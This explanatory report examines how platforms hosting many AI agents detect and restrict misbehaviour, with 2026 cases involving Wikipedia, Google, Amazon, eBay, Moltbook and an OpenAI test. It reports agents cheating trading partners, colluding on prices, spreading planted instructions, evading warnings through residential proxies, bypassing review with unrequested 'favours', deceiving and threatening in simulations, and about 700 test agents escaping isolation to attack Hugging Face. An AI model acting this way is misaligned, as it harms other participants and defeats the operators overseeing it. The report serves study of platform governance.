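# Restricting misbehaving AI agents on platforms that host many agents

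## What counts as misbehaviour on a shared platform, and what can an operator restrict?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. It plans, acts with its tools, observes the result and repeats. Agents belonging to different people and companies now meet on shared platforms such as forums, marketplaces, registries of agents and tools, and simulated economies. Some of them spam, cheat, free-ride on the work of others or fix prices together. A platform's operator, the organisation or community that runs it, can warn, fine, slow, suspend or ban these agents. It first has to decide what counts as misbehaviour, which is not obvious.

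### A marketplace of agents

In a marketplace where agents sell services to each other, one agent might translate contracts, another might check data, and a third might write code and buy the checks it needs. Each agent has a deployer, the person or company that started it and is responsible for it. The operator runs the listings, payments and ratings. Some people never enter the marketplace but ultimately pay, such as the customer who ordered the code.

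*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes sites that appeared in early 2026, including ClawGig and ClawTasks, which offer agents open gigs, service listings and bounties. Agents can join easily and verification is limited, so a client can hardly tell a reliable agent from a bad one until it has a work history. According to *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), problems are concentrated before a job, when the market determines which agents are credible, and after it, when someone must decide whether the work is acceptable and the payment due.

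Such a platform is hard to run because the agents do not work for it. As Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, an agent that pursues its own or its user's objective can comply with the market's goals, ignore them or undermine them. The operator's rules cover which actions it permits, what information participants see, how disputes are settled and what happens after a violation.

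### Defection

Suppose two agents exchange services each round. An agent cooperates by doing its share properly. It defects by handing over something worthless and keeping what the other delivered. With payoffs in arbitrary units:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each | agent 0, partner 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that defects gets 5 units instead of 3 if its partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner defects. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives the agent more whatever its partner does. But if both agents defect, they get 2 units in total instead of the 6 they would have got by cooperating.

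In general, defection is conduct that benefits the agent and harms the other participants. Cooperation is conduct that benefits the participants as a group, even though the agent would gain more by defecting. Neither definition requires the agent to understand or intend anything.

Current models do defect in this situation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four such dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs (2, 3, 0 and 1, in the same order). When their choices had no later consequences, the models defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they used extended reasoning.

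Their games in that condition were single encounters. If the same two agents meet repeatedly, a defector can lose many future payoffs of 3 by taking one payoff of 5, so cooperation can become the rational choice. But Tewolde and colleagues also found that cooperation based on repetition fell drastically when partners varied, as they constantly do in a large marketplace.

The payoffs in the table also show how cooperation can collapse. If one partner in ten defects and agents pair up at random, a cooperator earns 2.7 per round on average and a defector 4.6. Deployers who compare earnings will tend to copy the defectors or leave. By the time half the agents defect, a cooperator earns 1.5 and a defector 3, which is no more than every agent earned when all of them cooperated. The gap between the two narrows as defection spreads but never closes, so no single agent gains by returning to cooperation.

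Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a barter market of 18 language-model agents instructed to maximise their own utility. Each could accept a trade, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. In one version, the agents could talk to each other but had no other protection, and the researchers gradually added 16 scripted agents that always defected. The honest agents' earnings over 50 rounds fell by 11 per cent, from 318 to 283, but did not collapse. Agents could see their record with each partner and refuse to trade, so defectors risked losing future trades. This was a single run with a single model, but it is a reason not to assume that defection has no consequences in a market without formal sanctions.

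### Malfunction, hijacking and collusion

Three other kinds of trouble can look like defection from the operator's side, and each calls for a different response.

In a malfunction, the agent fails at its own task. For example, a translation arrives late because buyer and seller attached different meanings to a field called "deadline". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of cross-company misunderstanding in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls such miscoordination a "proper failure" that can be fixed technically, through shared standards and better error handling, whereas conflict and collusion arise because agents benefit from them. It is therefore useful to ask who gained. If nobody did, a fine would deter little, though a suspension may protect other participants until the deployer has repaired the agent.

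The test does not settle every case. A deployer may tell its agent to maximise earnings and assume it will deal honestly, and the agent may then cheat because its instructions did not forbid it. Reid and colleagues call the difference between what a deployer meant and what the agent does the specification-execution gap. If defection is defined by conduct, the agent has defected even if the deployer objects to what it did.

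An agent is hijacked when an outsider takes control of it, typically by planting instructions in text that the agent reads. These instructions can include an order to pass them on, which spreads the attack from agent to agent. A risk assessment cited by Reid and colleagues counted 506 attempts to plant instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for agents. Suspending a hijacked agent makes sense as containment, but as a punishment it falls on a victim rather than on the attacker, who gains from the hijacking. An operator might still fine careless deployers to make them secure their agents.

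Collusion is the awkward case because the agents are cooperating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from two failures to cooperate: miscoordination among agents with the same goal, and conflict among agents with different goals. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between sellers who are supposed to compete.

The payoff table also applies to pricing. Suppose two translation agents bid for the same jobs, where "cooperate" means keeping the price high and "defect" means undercutting. If both keep the price high, they earn 3 each, but an agent that undercuts alone wins the work and earns 5. Buyers, who are not in the table, pay more when the agents cooperate, so here the operator wants the agents to defect. An operator that judged its marketplace by how rarely agents defected would count a cartel as a success.

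To protect honest trade, an operator publishes track records so that partners can recognise a cheat. To break up a cartel, it may have to hide information. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price without immediate detection, which makes the arrangement unstable (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*). Collusion also tends to produce fewer complaints than cheating, since the deployers of the colluding agents usually profit while consumers pay. Pricing agents can even settle on high prices without an agreement, because each has learned that rivals match every cut. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of telling such conduct from useful coordination the boundary problem, and they warn that heavy-handed sanctions could make agents avoid legitimate cooperation too.

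### The means of restriction

Idowu and colleagues divide sanctions into three groups, according to whether they affect an agent's reward or score, its capabilities, or its participation. They designed the groups for collusion, but the groups also work for other misconduct. The table applies them to the marketplace, though where it places warnings and rate limits is not from their list.

| Measure | Effect in the marketplace | Group |
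|---|---|---|
| Warning | The deployer learns which rule the agent broke | None yet; a first step |
| Fine or lower score | The agent loses money or a deposit, or drops in the rankings | Reward |
| Rate limit | The agent may send ten bids an hour instead of a thousand | Capability |
| Loss of tools or channels | The agent can no longer send private messages or call certain services | Capability |
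| Probation | The agent sees only small jobs, under closer scrutiny | Participation (soft exclusion) |
| Suspension | The agent is off the platform for a fixed time | Participation (hard exclusion) |
| Ban | The agent is off the platform with no end date | Participation (permanent debarment) |

Operators can arrange these measures as graduated sanctions, which start mild and become harsher with repeated or more serious violations. Ng and Shen used such sanctions in one version of their market. An automatic regulator first warned an agent, then fined it 2, 4 and 6 units, then suspended it for three rounds, and eased the sanctions after two clean rounds. It had four triggers: cheating in more than 40 per cent of recent trades, cheating the same partner three times within five rounds, low production, and too few completed trades. An idle or broken agent would set off the last two, so the regulator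 could punish a malfunction in the same way as fraud.

Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and legal liability, which keep many employees in line, do not apply to an agent. A fine can influence an agent directly if the agent has information about it and a goal that the fine sets back. Otherwise the fine has to work through the deployer, who loses income and may correct or withdraw the agent. How large the penalty must be depends on the chance of getting caught.

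### Whom to restrict, and by what route

An operator can restrict only the agents it judges to have misbehaved (selective restriction), or it can restrict all agents or a whole class of them, regardless of what each one did (blanket restriction). Idowu and colleagues want human operators to be able to freeze the whole environment or suspend specific agents in an emergency.

A blanket penalty is a weak incentive. If the operator deducts 2 units from every agent each round, the cooperator's 3 becomes 1 and the lone defector's 5 becomes 3, so defecting still yields 2 units more than cooperating. A penalty has to fall more heavily on defectors to change that difference. Blanket limits can still help by restricting what agents are able to do. A cap on messages, for example, limits a spammer and hardly affects anyone else. Reid and colleagues also propose quotas for shared resources and a system-wide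 pause when total use passes a threshold. In these cases the harm comes from the combined use of many agents, each taking a modest amount, so there may be no single offender to restrict.

In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) distinguish institutional sanctions, where a single authority enforces the rules, from social ones, where agents police one another. An agent usually has to give something up to punish a peer. In the version of Ng and Shen's market that relied on peer punishment, an agent could spend 1 unit to take 3 from another. Honest agents in that version earned 685 units over the whole run, compared with 1,288 under the automatic regulator and 1,209 with communication alone.

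Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to free-riding, with each agent leaving others to do the punishing. That cannot be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished, the market should have performed like the communication-only one, but it earned little more than half as much. It was already far behind (189 against 318) in the first 50 rounds, before any scripted defector had arrived. The punishments may be part of the cause, since each one destroys 4 units in total, but each version was run only once, which is too few to tell.

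An operator can also try to make misconduct impossible instead of penalising it afterwards, an approach that researchers on multi-agent systems call regimentation. In the marketplace, the operator could hold the buyer's money in escrow until the file arrives, so that a seller cannot take payment and deliver nothing. Similarly, in the best-performing version of Ng and Shen's market, two agents could hand a trade to a neutral mediator, after which neither could defect. Honest agents in that version earned 1,556 units.

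*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) observes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. Escrow, for example, can confirm that a translation arrived but not that it is accurate. The simulated traders exchanged countable goods, which software can check perfectly, so mediation was probably easier there than it would be with services. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that a hard constraint leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver who speeds in an emergency. A strict cap on bids would likewise stop an agent that had to replace fifty failed suppliers after an outage.

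### How far the operator's power reaches

All of these measures require someone who can apply them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that binds all the agents in an interaction.

Under singular governance, one organisation owns every agent. It can rewrite an agent's instructions, change its permissions or shut it down. Trust depends on knowing where each agent came from.

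Under federated governance, several organisations send agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The marketplace is a form of this in which a single mediating party sets the terms and the participants' interests diverge. Each deployer governs its own agents, while the operator governs what passes between them through the contract that deployers accept and the infrastructure it runs (accounts, message formats, payments and logs). The operator can suspend a seller's account, but it cannot correct the seller's agent itself. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) therefore treats platform-side incentives as what a marketplace operator controls. An operator that wants more, such as access to an agent's reasoning logs, has to write that into the terms of participation.

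In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, so nobody can issue identities to all of them or shut them all down. A deployer can restrict its own agents and decline to deal with others, and groups of deployers can agree on common standards, but they cannot restrict an agent that stays outside those standards.

The tiers are less separate in practice, because a marketplace that lets anyone register an agent without proving who is behind it shares part of the open environment's problem. Conventional platforms can use transaction histories and identity checks to help enforce an exclusion. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that where anyone can create an identity without permission, a deployer can abandon an agent with a bad record and replace it at relatively low cost.

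## What have platforms done about misbehaving agents so far?

There are few public cases from 2025 and 2026. Most come from an encyclopedia, a coding service and online shops, not from marketplaces where agents trade with each other, so they show more about how operators act than about how other agents respond. Operators objected to something the agent had done, objected that it had not identified itself, or did not admit agents of its class at all. They often gave several of these reasons together.

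### Restrictions for conduct

In the first week of March 2026, an AI agent began editing Wikipedia under the account name TomWikiAssist. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, had deployed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that Jacobs had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. The agent researched and wrote new articles by itself.

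A volunteer editor noticed the articles and contacted the account, which immediately admitted to being an AI system. ForkLog reports that another editor, Ilyas Lebleu, then blocked it under Wikipedia's rule against unregistered bots. The block has no end date. The rule requires bots to have permission, so the editors did not have to show that the articles were bad. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*, they still discussed how to handle it at length on the account's talk page.

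The agent then published several blog posts against the decision. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent as writing, "What I know is that I wrote those articles." The posts defended the edits as properly sourced and objected that editors had questioned whether the agent was real enough to choose its own topics. They drew attention to the case, but they are poor evidence of how a ban affects an agent's conduct, since a model will readily produce a complaint in the style of a wronged contributor.

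The agent also gave its deployer's full name without being asked. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing users' real identities. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, editors wanted to know which human was responsible, but the name came from an automated account that could have invented it.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making machine-written edits across many articles and ignoring warnings. It also used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections to make it look like an ordinary household's. The Wikipedian reports that this account admitted nothing. It stopped editing, and Wikipedia blocked it too. TomWikiAssist had been much easier to catch because of its honest answer.

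Wikipedia also tightened its general rule that month. The old guideline only barred using AI to generate new articles from scratch. The new one, which Lebleu proposed, prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, except to suggest copyedits or help with translation. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* quotes Lebleu as worrying that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". The rule covers both agents and humans who use language models, and registering an agent like TomWikiAssist would presumably no longer be enough to let it write articles.

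Antigravity is Google's platform for building software with AI agents. Google cut off some subscribers who had used their Antigravity login to connect its models to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves. According to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users*, Google said these connections drew so heavily on the models that they overwhelmed the system for other customers.

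Around 12 to 14 February 2026, users began to see errors and a one-line notice that Google had disabled the service in their account for breaking its terms. They had received no warning email or grace period and could see no obvious way to appeal, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports. Some were paying $250 a month. One of them, in the forum post *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, pointed to another subscriber who had waited four days without a reply. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reported automated rejections of appeals and said that when one developer opened a new account, Google immediately restricted it.

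The restriction may also have been too broad. Some users claimed on social media that they had lost their whole Google account, and the blogger DeepakNess (2026) came across one who said he had connected OpenClaw to Gmail but had never used it with Antigravity. If these self-reports are accurate, the penalty extended to email and other services unrelated to the overload.

On 27 February, Google announced that it was welcoming back everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. PiunikaWeb (2026) notes that this went further than an earlier hint that only "eligible" users would return. Google kept the prohibition, now listing OpenClaw and two other tools by name, but promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future. It advised anyone who wanted to use outside tools to do so with an API key. API use is normally billed by volume, whereas a subscription has a fixed price, so revenue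 is a plausible motive alongside the overload. The rule also depends on which tool a subscriber connects, not on how much traffic it causes, so even a light user of OpenClaw breaks it.

In response to the cut-off, OpenClaw's author said he would remove the tool's support for Antigravity and warned users to be careful. This effect reached beyond the restricted accounts, but it was a human developer's reaction to a sanction, not a change in how agents behave.

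In a smaller case, the operator restricted an action but not the agent itself. In October 2026, the news site The Verge found that Meta's personal agent, Muse, could hold items on The RealReal, a resale site for designer goods, by repeatedly adding them to a user's cart, which kept other shoppers from buying them. The RealReal updated its bot protection after the report, according to The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* (2026).

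### Failure to identify as an agent

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example through a user-agent string, a short text that names the software sending a request. The terms also limit agents to the public parts of the site, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains. Amazon has enforced these terms against one company in court and against another with a technical block.

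The lawsuit concerns Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an Assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity then chose not to give the Assistant's requests a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Disclosure rules are weak when an operator intends to exclude every agent that identifies itself, because a deployer who wants access then has a reason not to disclose.

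Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction temporarily barring Comet from making purchases on Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the injunction about a week later (Weld, 2026, *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping*) and vacated it on 4 August.

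The appeals court based its reasoning on how the Assistant works. The user gives it a task in a browser on the user's own computer. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to navigate. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. Amazon had argued that the Assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers tell it how to navigate. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* notes that the court found almost no earlier case law on the question.

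The judges also worried that a broad reading of an anti-hacking law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They limited the ruling to the facts of the case. The ruling makes hacking law harder to use against a company that builds an agent, but it does not require platforms to allow agents. Platforms can still enforce their terms of service and block agents by technical means.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and lost on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about what its servers did. Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that a district judge trimmed that complaint at the start of December but let the claims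 about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Some short accounts, such as SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*, wrongly describe the case as dismissed, when the appeals court had only lifted a temporary order. No court has yet given a final judgment on whether Perplexity broke Amazon's rules.

Amazon blocked Muse, an agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026 to handle tasks such as email, bookings and shopping. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Unlike some of Google's subscribers, these users learned which rule was at issue.

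Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and that Meta had never announced it would enter the store. It also said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods and uses them from secure storage. The two statements could both be true, since an agent can store a password and use it without the model reading it. Either way, Amazon's concern about an undisclosed third party accessing customer accounts would remain.

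Commercial interest is a plausible motive too. Amazon is expected to earn nearly 84 billion dollars from advertising in 2026, much of it from merchants who pay for higher placement in search results (The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?*). An agent that goes straight to a product skips those placements. Amazon also has its own shopping agents. One, Buy for Me, shops on other companies' sites, and Amazon says the agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out (Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*). Amazon can therefore claim to follow the standard it demands of Meta, although it also gains from keeping a rival out.

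The later negotiations suggest that Amazon had commercial reasons for the block. By November, Amazon and Meta were discussing an end to it but had not reached an agreement, and the main issues were advertising and the display of search results, according to a Fortune report relayed by UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company did not rule out external agents if there was a fair exchange of value. If misconduct had been the only problem, Meta could have ended the block by making Muse identify itself.

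### Restriction by class

Amazon's restrictions go beyond undisclosed agents. The company allows no external agent to browse its store or buy there, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. It had been moving toward this policy for at least a year. In August 2025, Amazon added six AI-related crawlers to its robots.txt, the public file in which a website lists the automated visitors it does not want, Digiday reported. By November it had added the agent that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). These entries served as notice that the agents were unwelcome, but could not stop a program that ignored them.

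eBay wrote its restriction into its user agreement. From 20 February 2026, the agreement has banned "buy-for-me" agents, bots driven by language models, and any other automated process that places orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Maruccia, in *eBay bans AI agents from shopping, but hints at future approved bots*, reads the exception as an opening for agents that eBay approves. The clause applies to the way an order comes about. An agent that bought a single watch for a willing customer and paid on time would still break it.

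Until November, Muse could search eBay and retrieve listings even though it was not allowed to place orders. Then a user who had received a daily digest of watches for sale found that Muse could no longer retrieve anything from the site. The Verge tried other searches and got the same result, according to Infobae's *Muse, el asistente de compras con IA de Meta* (2026). After the block, Muse sometimes sent users instead to outside sites that copied eBay's listings, where eBay has no control over what buyers see.

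eBay's spokesperson declined to say whether the company had introduced new limits. She described its approach to outside agents as selective and said it had restricted access in certain cases, including unauthorised scraping and the use of its data to train models. After The Verge published its report, she added that there was no blanket ban. eBay never explained why Muse had lost access, and by 12 November the agent's access appeared inconsistent. An outsider cannot tell whether eBay had judged Muse's conduct, was enforcing a rule against a class of agents, or had merely changed its bot filters. Meta would find it equally hard to know what to correct.

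eBay has a commercial interest here as well. Génération-NT's *eBay déclare la guerre aux agents IA autonomes pour le shopping* points out that agents built to find the best price could lower the final prices of auctions, and with them the commission that eBay takes from each sale. Other retailers have judged their interests differently. Shopify has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to shopping agents, and Walmart and Best Buy have welcomed them too, while Target lets agents browse in some cases and blocks them in others.

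Platforms have lost little business by refusing agents so far. Infobae reports that Uber completed only four rides ordered through third-party assistants in the third quarter of 2026, and that DoorDash counted "several hundred" such orders out of 993 million in total. With so little business at stake, operators have little reason to separate honest agents from the rest. That could change if agents bring in a larger share of sales.

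### Moltbook and the attack on Hugging Face

Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, is a forum built for agents, so its operator cannot simply ban them all. It is the usual example of weak enforcement. The planted instructions that Reid and colleagues cite show that hostile text reached the forum, but not how much of it the operator removed, and a strictly moderated forum could also attract many attempts. TomWikiAssist took its complaints about Wikipedia to Moltbook, according to an automated summary of *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook*, so a ban on one platform did not stop the agent from reaching an audience on another. The same summary describes Moltbook as owned by Meta. If that is right, Meta, whose own agent Amazon blocked, also has to decide which agents to block from Moltbook.

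The most serious incident happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. OpenAI first paused one part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported that month. In September, after further incidents, it paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. This blanket restriction did not depend on what any single agent had done. OpenAI could impose it because it ran every agent concerned, whereas Amazon can bar Muse from its store but cannot switch Muse off.

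### Which restrictions were selective?

| Case | Reason the operator gave | Who lost access | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, TomWikiAssist | Unregistered bot | One account | None reported |
| Google, OpenClaw | Overload through outside tools | Subscribers who had connected such tools | Google restored the accounts on 27 February |
| Amazon, Muse | Undisclosed and unauthorised agent | Everyone who used Muse in the store | Talks between the two companies |
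| eBay, Muse | None for Muse itself | Muse's users, intermittently | Permission from eBay |
| OpenAI, its own agents | Incidents during tests and training | All its most capable models | OpenAI resumes once it trusts new safeguards |

Wikipedia's block is the clearest case of selective restriction. Google's was also selective, but it targeted accounts based on the tool they had connected. Amazon's block of Muse is harder to classify. If Muse counts as one agent, Amazon restricted one offender. But more than 10 million people had set up the app by October, each with their own tasks for it, and the block stopped all of them from using it in the store. For each user, it was a blanket restriction that their copy could not have prevented by behaving well.

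None of the reports on these cases measures whether a restriction changed how other agents behaved. HermeneuticMind came to the editors' attention within weeks of TomWikiAssist's first edits, so the block did not deter every deployer. But nobody knows how many others stayed away because of it, or whether HermeneuticMind's deployer had heard of it. To find out, an operator would have to record how often agents broke a rule before and after a ban, and compare them with agents that could not have learned of it.

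## How can an operator tell which agents are defecting?

To restrict only the offenders, an operator has to trace each violation to a particular agent. It can use five kinds of record, but any of them can make an innocent agent look guilty.

| Record | What it can reveal | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and messages | Spam, threats, requests for passwords | The agent repeated text that an outsider planted |
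| Actions | Edits or tool calls that a rule forbids | Another agent asked for help |
| Timing | Floods of posts, breaks in a schedule | An outage, or a deployer testing the agent |
| Transactions | Payment taken and nothing delivered | A malfunction, or a dispute over terms |
| Links between accounts | One party behind several identities | A deployer openly running several agents |

The operator usually cannot see an agent's instructions, memory or intent. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang et al., 2026) points out that many monitoring methods need either privileged access to execution traces (logs of an agent's internal steps) or a long history of interactions. A forum that anyone's agent can join often has neither.

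### Rules for single acts

The simplest method is to compare each act with a rule. Software can check whether a seller delivered on time or whether an agent sent more bids than its limit allows. This works on a first offence and gives the deployer a definite reason for the restriction, but it catches only violations that are visible in the act itself. When Al-Lawati and colleagues had a language model classify posts and comments by their text alone, it caught only half of the malicious agents, which had been told to hide their purpose, and wrongly flagged 5.5 per cent of the benign ones.

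An agent can also break a rule without any hidden purpose. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave agents separate tasks in a shared workspace. Each agent could edit its own files, but changes to other agents' files had to go through a reviewer. Suppose agent A needs a change to a settings file that agent B owns, and the reviewer is unavailable. B has permission to edit the file, so it can make the change for A without review, which the researchers call a favour.

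The agents were not told to help each other and had no shared reward. Across four models, favours still occurred in 58.8 per cent of runs on FavorBench, a benchmark built for the purpose, and in 95 per cent on an adaptation of CooperBench, which uses realistic code repositories. The reviewer failures were built into the experiment, so these figures don't show how often agents bypass a review process that works. Some FavorBench tasks were traps, in which a careless favour would break something for an absent team. On those tasks, 43.7 per cent of completed favours harmed that team, although a safe alternative existed for every such change.

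Favours are hard to spot because B never exceeds its permissions. An access log shows only an owner editing its own file, and questioning B wouldn't reveal a hidden motive because it has none. However, the edit has nothing to do with B's own task. Choudhury and colleagues therefore propose that an agent may directly change only the resources that its current task requires it to change, even if it owns others. In symbols, agent *j* may make an edit only if *W* ⊆ *T<sub>j</sub>*, where *W* is the set of resources the edit changes and *T<sub>j</sub>* is the set its task covers. Every unreviewed favour breaks this rule by definition, including harmless ones. To apply the rule, the operator also has to know each agent's task. A company running its own agents already knows this, but a marketplace would have to make deployers declare it.

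B has not defected, because it gained nothing from the edit. A did gain from it, but may have done nothing wrong either, because in some favours, which the researchers call "volunteered", the owner acts on a request addressed only to the reviewer. A ban would be a strange response. Repairing the review process or warning B's deployer would address the cause more directly.

### Harm with several causes

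The damage in that example depended on A's need, B's edit and the reviewer's absence. An operator that wants to restrict one agent has to decide how much of a joint outcome to attribute to that agent. One test is whether the harm would still have occurred if the agent had behaved properly.

This test fails in a common kind of case, where several agents each take slightly more than their share. Suppose five agents share a computing service that overloads above 50 units an hour, so each agent's fair share is 10. If four agents take 10 and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60. The fifth agent could have prevented the overload by keeping to its share, so the test identifies it. If all five take 12, the total is again 60, but it would still have been 58 if any one of them had taken only 10. The test therefore identifies none of them, although together they caused the overload. An operator that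 measures only the total cannot tell the two cases apart.

Individual quotas let an operator identify defectors when resources are countable, because whether an agent exceeded its quota doesn't depend on what the others did. But many joint outcomes don't divide naturally into individual shares. If three agents write a faulty report together, one may have supplied a wrong figure that another should have checked. Collusion is also hard to attribute to individual agents, because the evidence is often the pattern of prices across a market rather than any single bid.

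The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides responsibility for an outcome among agents. It averages what an agent adds to the outcome over every order in which the agents could have joined. To calculate it, the operator would have to know what every possible subset of agents would have produced, and 20 agents form more than a million subsets. In practice, operators can more easily write rules about individual conduct than divide blame afterwards.

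### Patterns over an agent's history

Twenty failed deliveries are stronger evidence of defection than one, which may be an accident. Ng and Shen's automatic regulator applied this idea by judging agents on their recent trades, with a limit of 40 per cent cheating.

An operator can detect a change in behaviour sooner if it measures an agent's cheating rate over recent trades only. Suppose an agent completes 50 honest trades and then cheats in every later one. Its cheating rate over its whole history passes 40 per cent only at the 34th cheat, whereas its rate over the last ten trades passes 40 per cent at the fifth. But a short window also catches more honest agents that have had a run of bad luck.

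*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied how much damage one uncooperative agent can do, including one that cooperates at first. The experiments used GovSim, a simulation with up to 12 rounds. In each round, four language-model agents discuss how to use a shared resource and then choose their actions. One of the four followed an uncooperative strategy: greed, deception, threats, punishment, moving first to dictate terms, or panic buying. Before each run, another model wrote five plans for the chosen strategy, discarded those that broke the rules, and picked the one that scored highest for being profitable, persuasive, true to the strategy and hard to detect. After each round, that model revised the rest of the plan in response to what the other agents had done.

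One of the agents with a punishment plan took between 6 and 8 units a round for six rounds, within the limit of 8 that it had announced. When another agent took 15, the first agent switched to 40 units a round for the rest of the game. An operator who looked only at its catches would have seen no sign of the plan until the seventh round, although the agent had threatened to do exactly this in its messages.

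With four cooperative agents built on GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini, the resource survived all 12 rounds in every run. With one uncooperative agent, it lasted an average of 6.0 and 5.2 rounds, respectively. The comparison was less clear with weaker models. Groups built on Mistral-7B exhausted the resource after one round even when every agent was supposed to cooperate.

The researchers also compared three environments (fishing, sheep and pollution). They used an index that combines how long the resource lasts, how much the agents gain, how equally they share and how rarely they overuse it. The index fell by 80 per cent with fishing (from 100 to 20), 85 per cent with sheep and 84 per cent with pollution. But the agent in this comparison made open threats, so these figures do not measure the damage from hidden defection.

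The evidence on hidden defection comes only from the fishing environment, where the deceptive agent left the resource intact for longer than the greedy one did. Slower damage gives an operator more time to notice it. Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not test any detection method, and their score for being hard to detect deserves little trust, because a greedy plan received full marks even though "Maximum extraction mode" appeared in its opening message.

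### Was it the agent or its human?

An operator that finds a misbehaving account still has to work out whether the agent acted by itself or a human told it what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the regularity of posting times to tell the two apart.

OpenClaw, the software behind many Moltbook agents, wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. The agent reads the forum, decides whether to post and goes dormant again. A human can also prompt it at any time, which makes its posting less regular. For each account with at least three posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4.2, 3.8 and 4 hours give about 0.04, while gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 11 and 0.7 hours give more than 1.5. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1 as a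 sign of human prompting.

The method gives no clear answer for most agents. Only 7,807 of the 22,020 agents had posted often enough to classify. Of those, 26.5 per cent looked autonomous, 36.8 per cent looked human-driven and 36.7 per cent fell in between.

Li checked the result against other signs of human involvement. Among the most irregular posters, 28.5 per cent had owners whose Twitter accounts had no followers, compared with 18.3 per cent of the most regular. The difference is in the expected direction, but the link is too weak to use for judging any single account.

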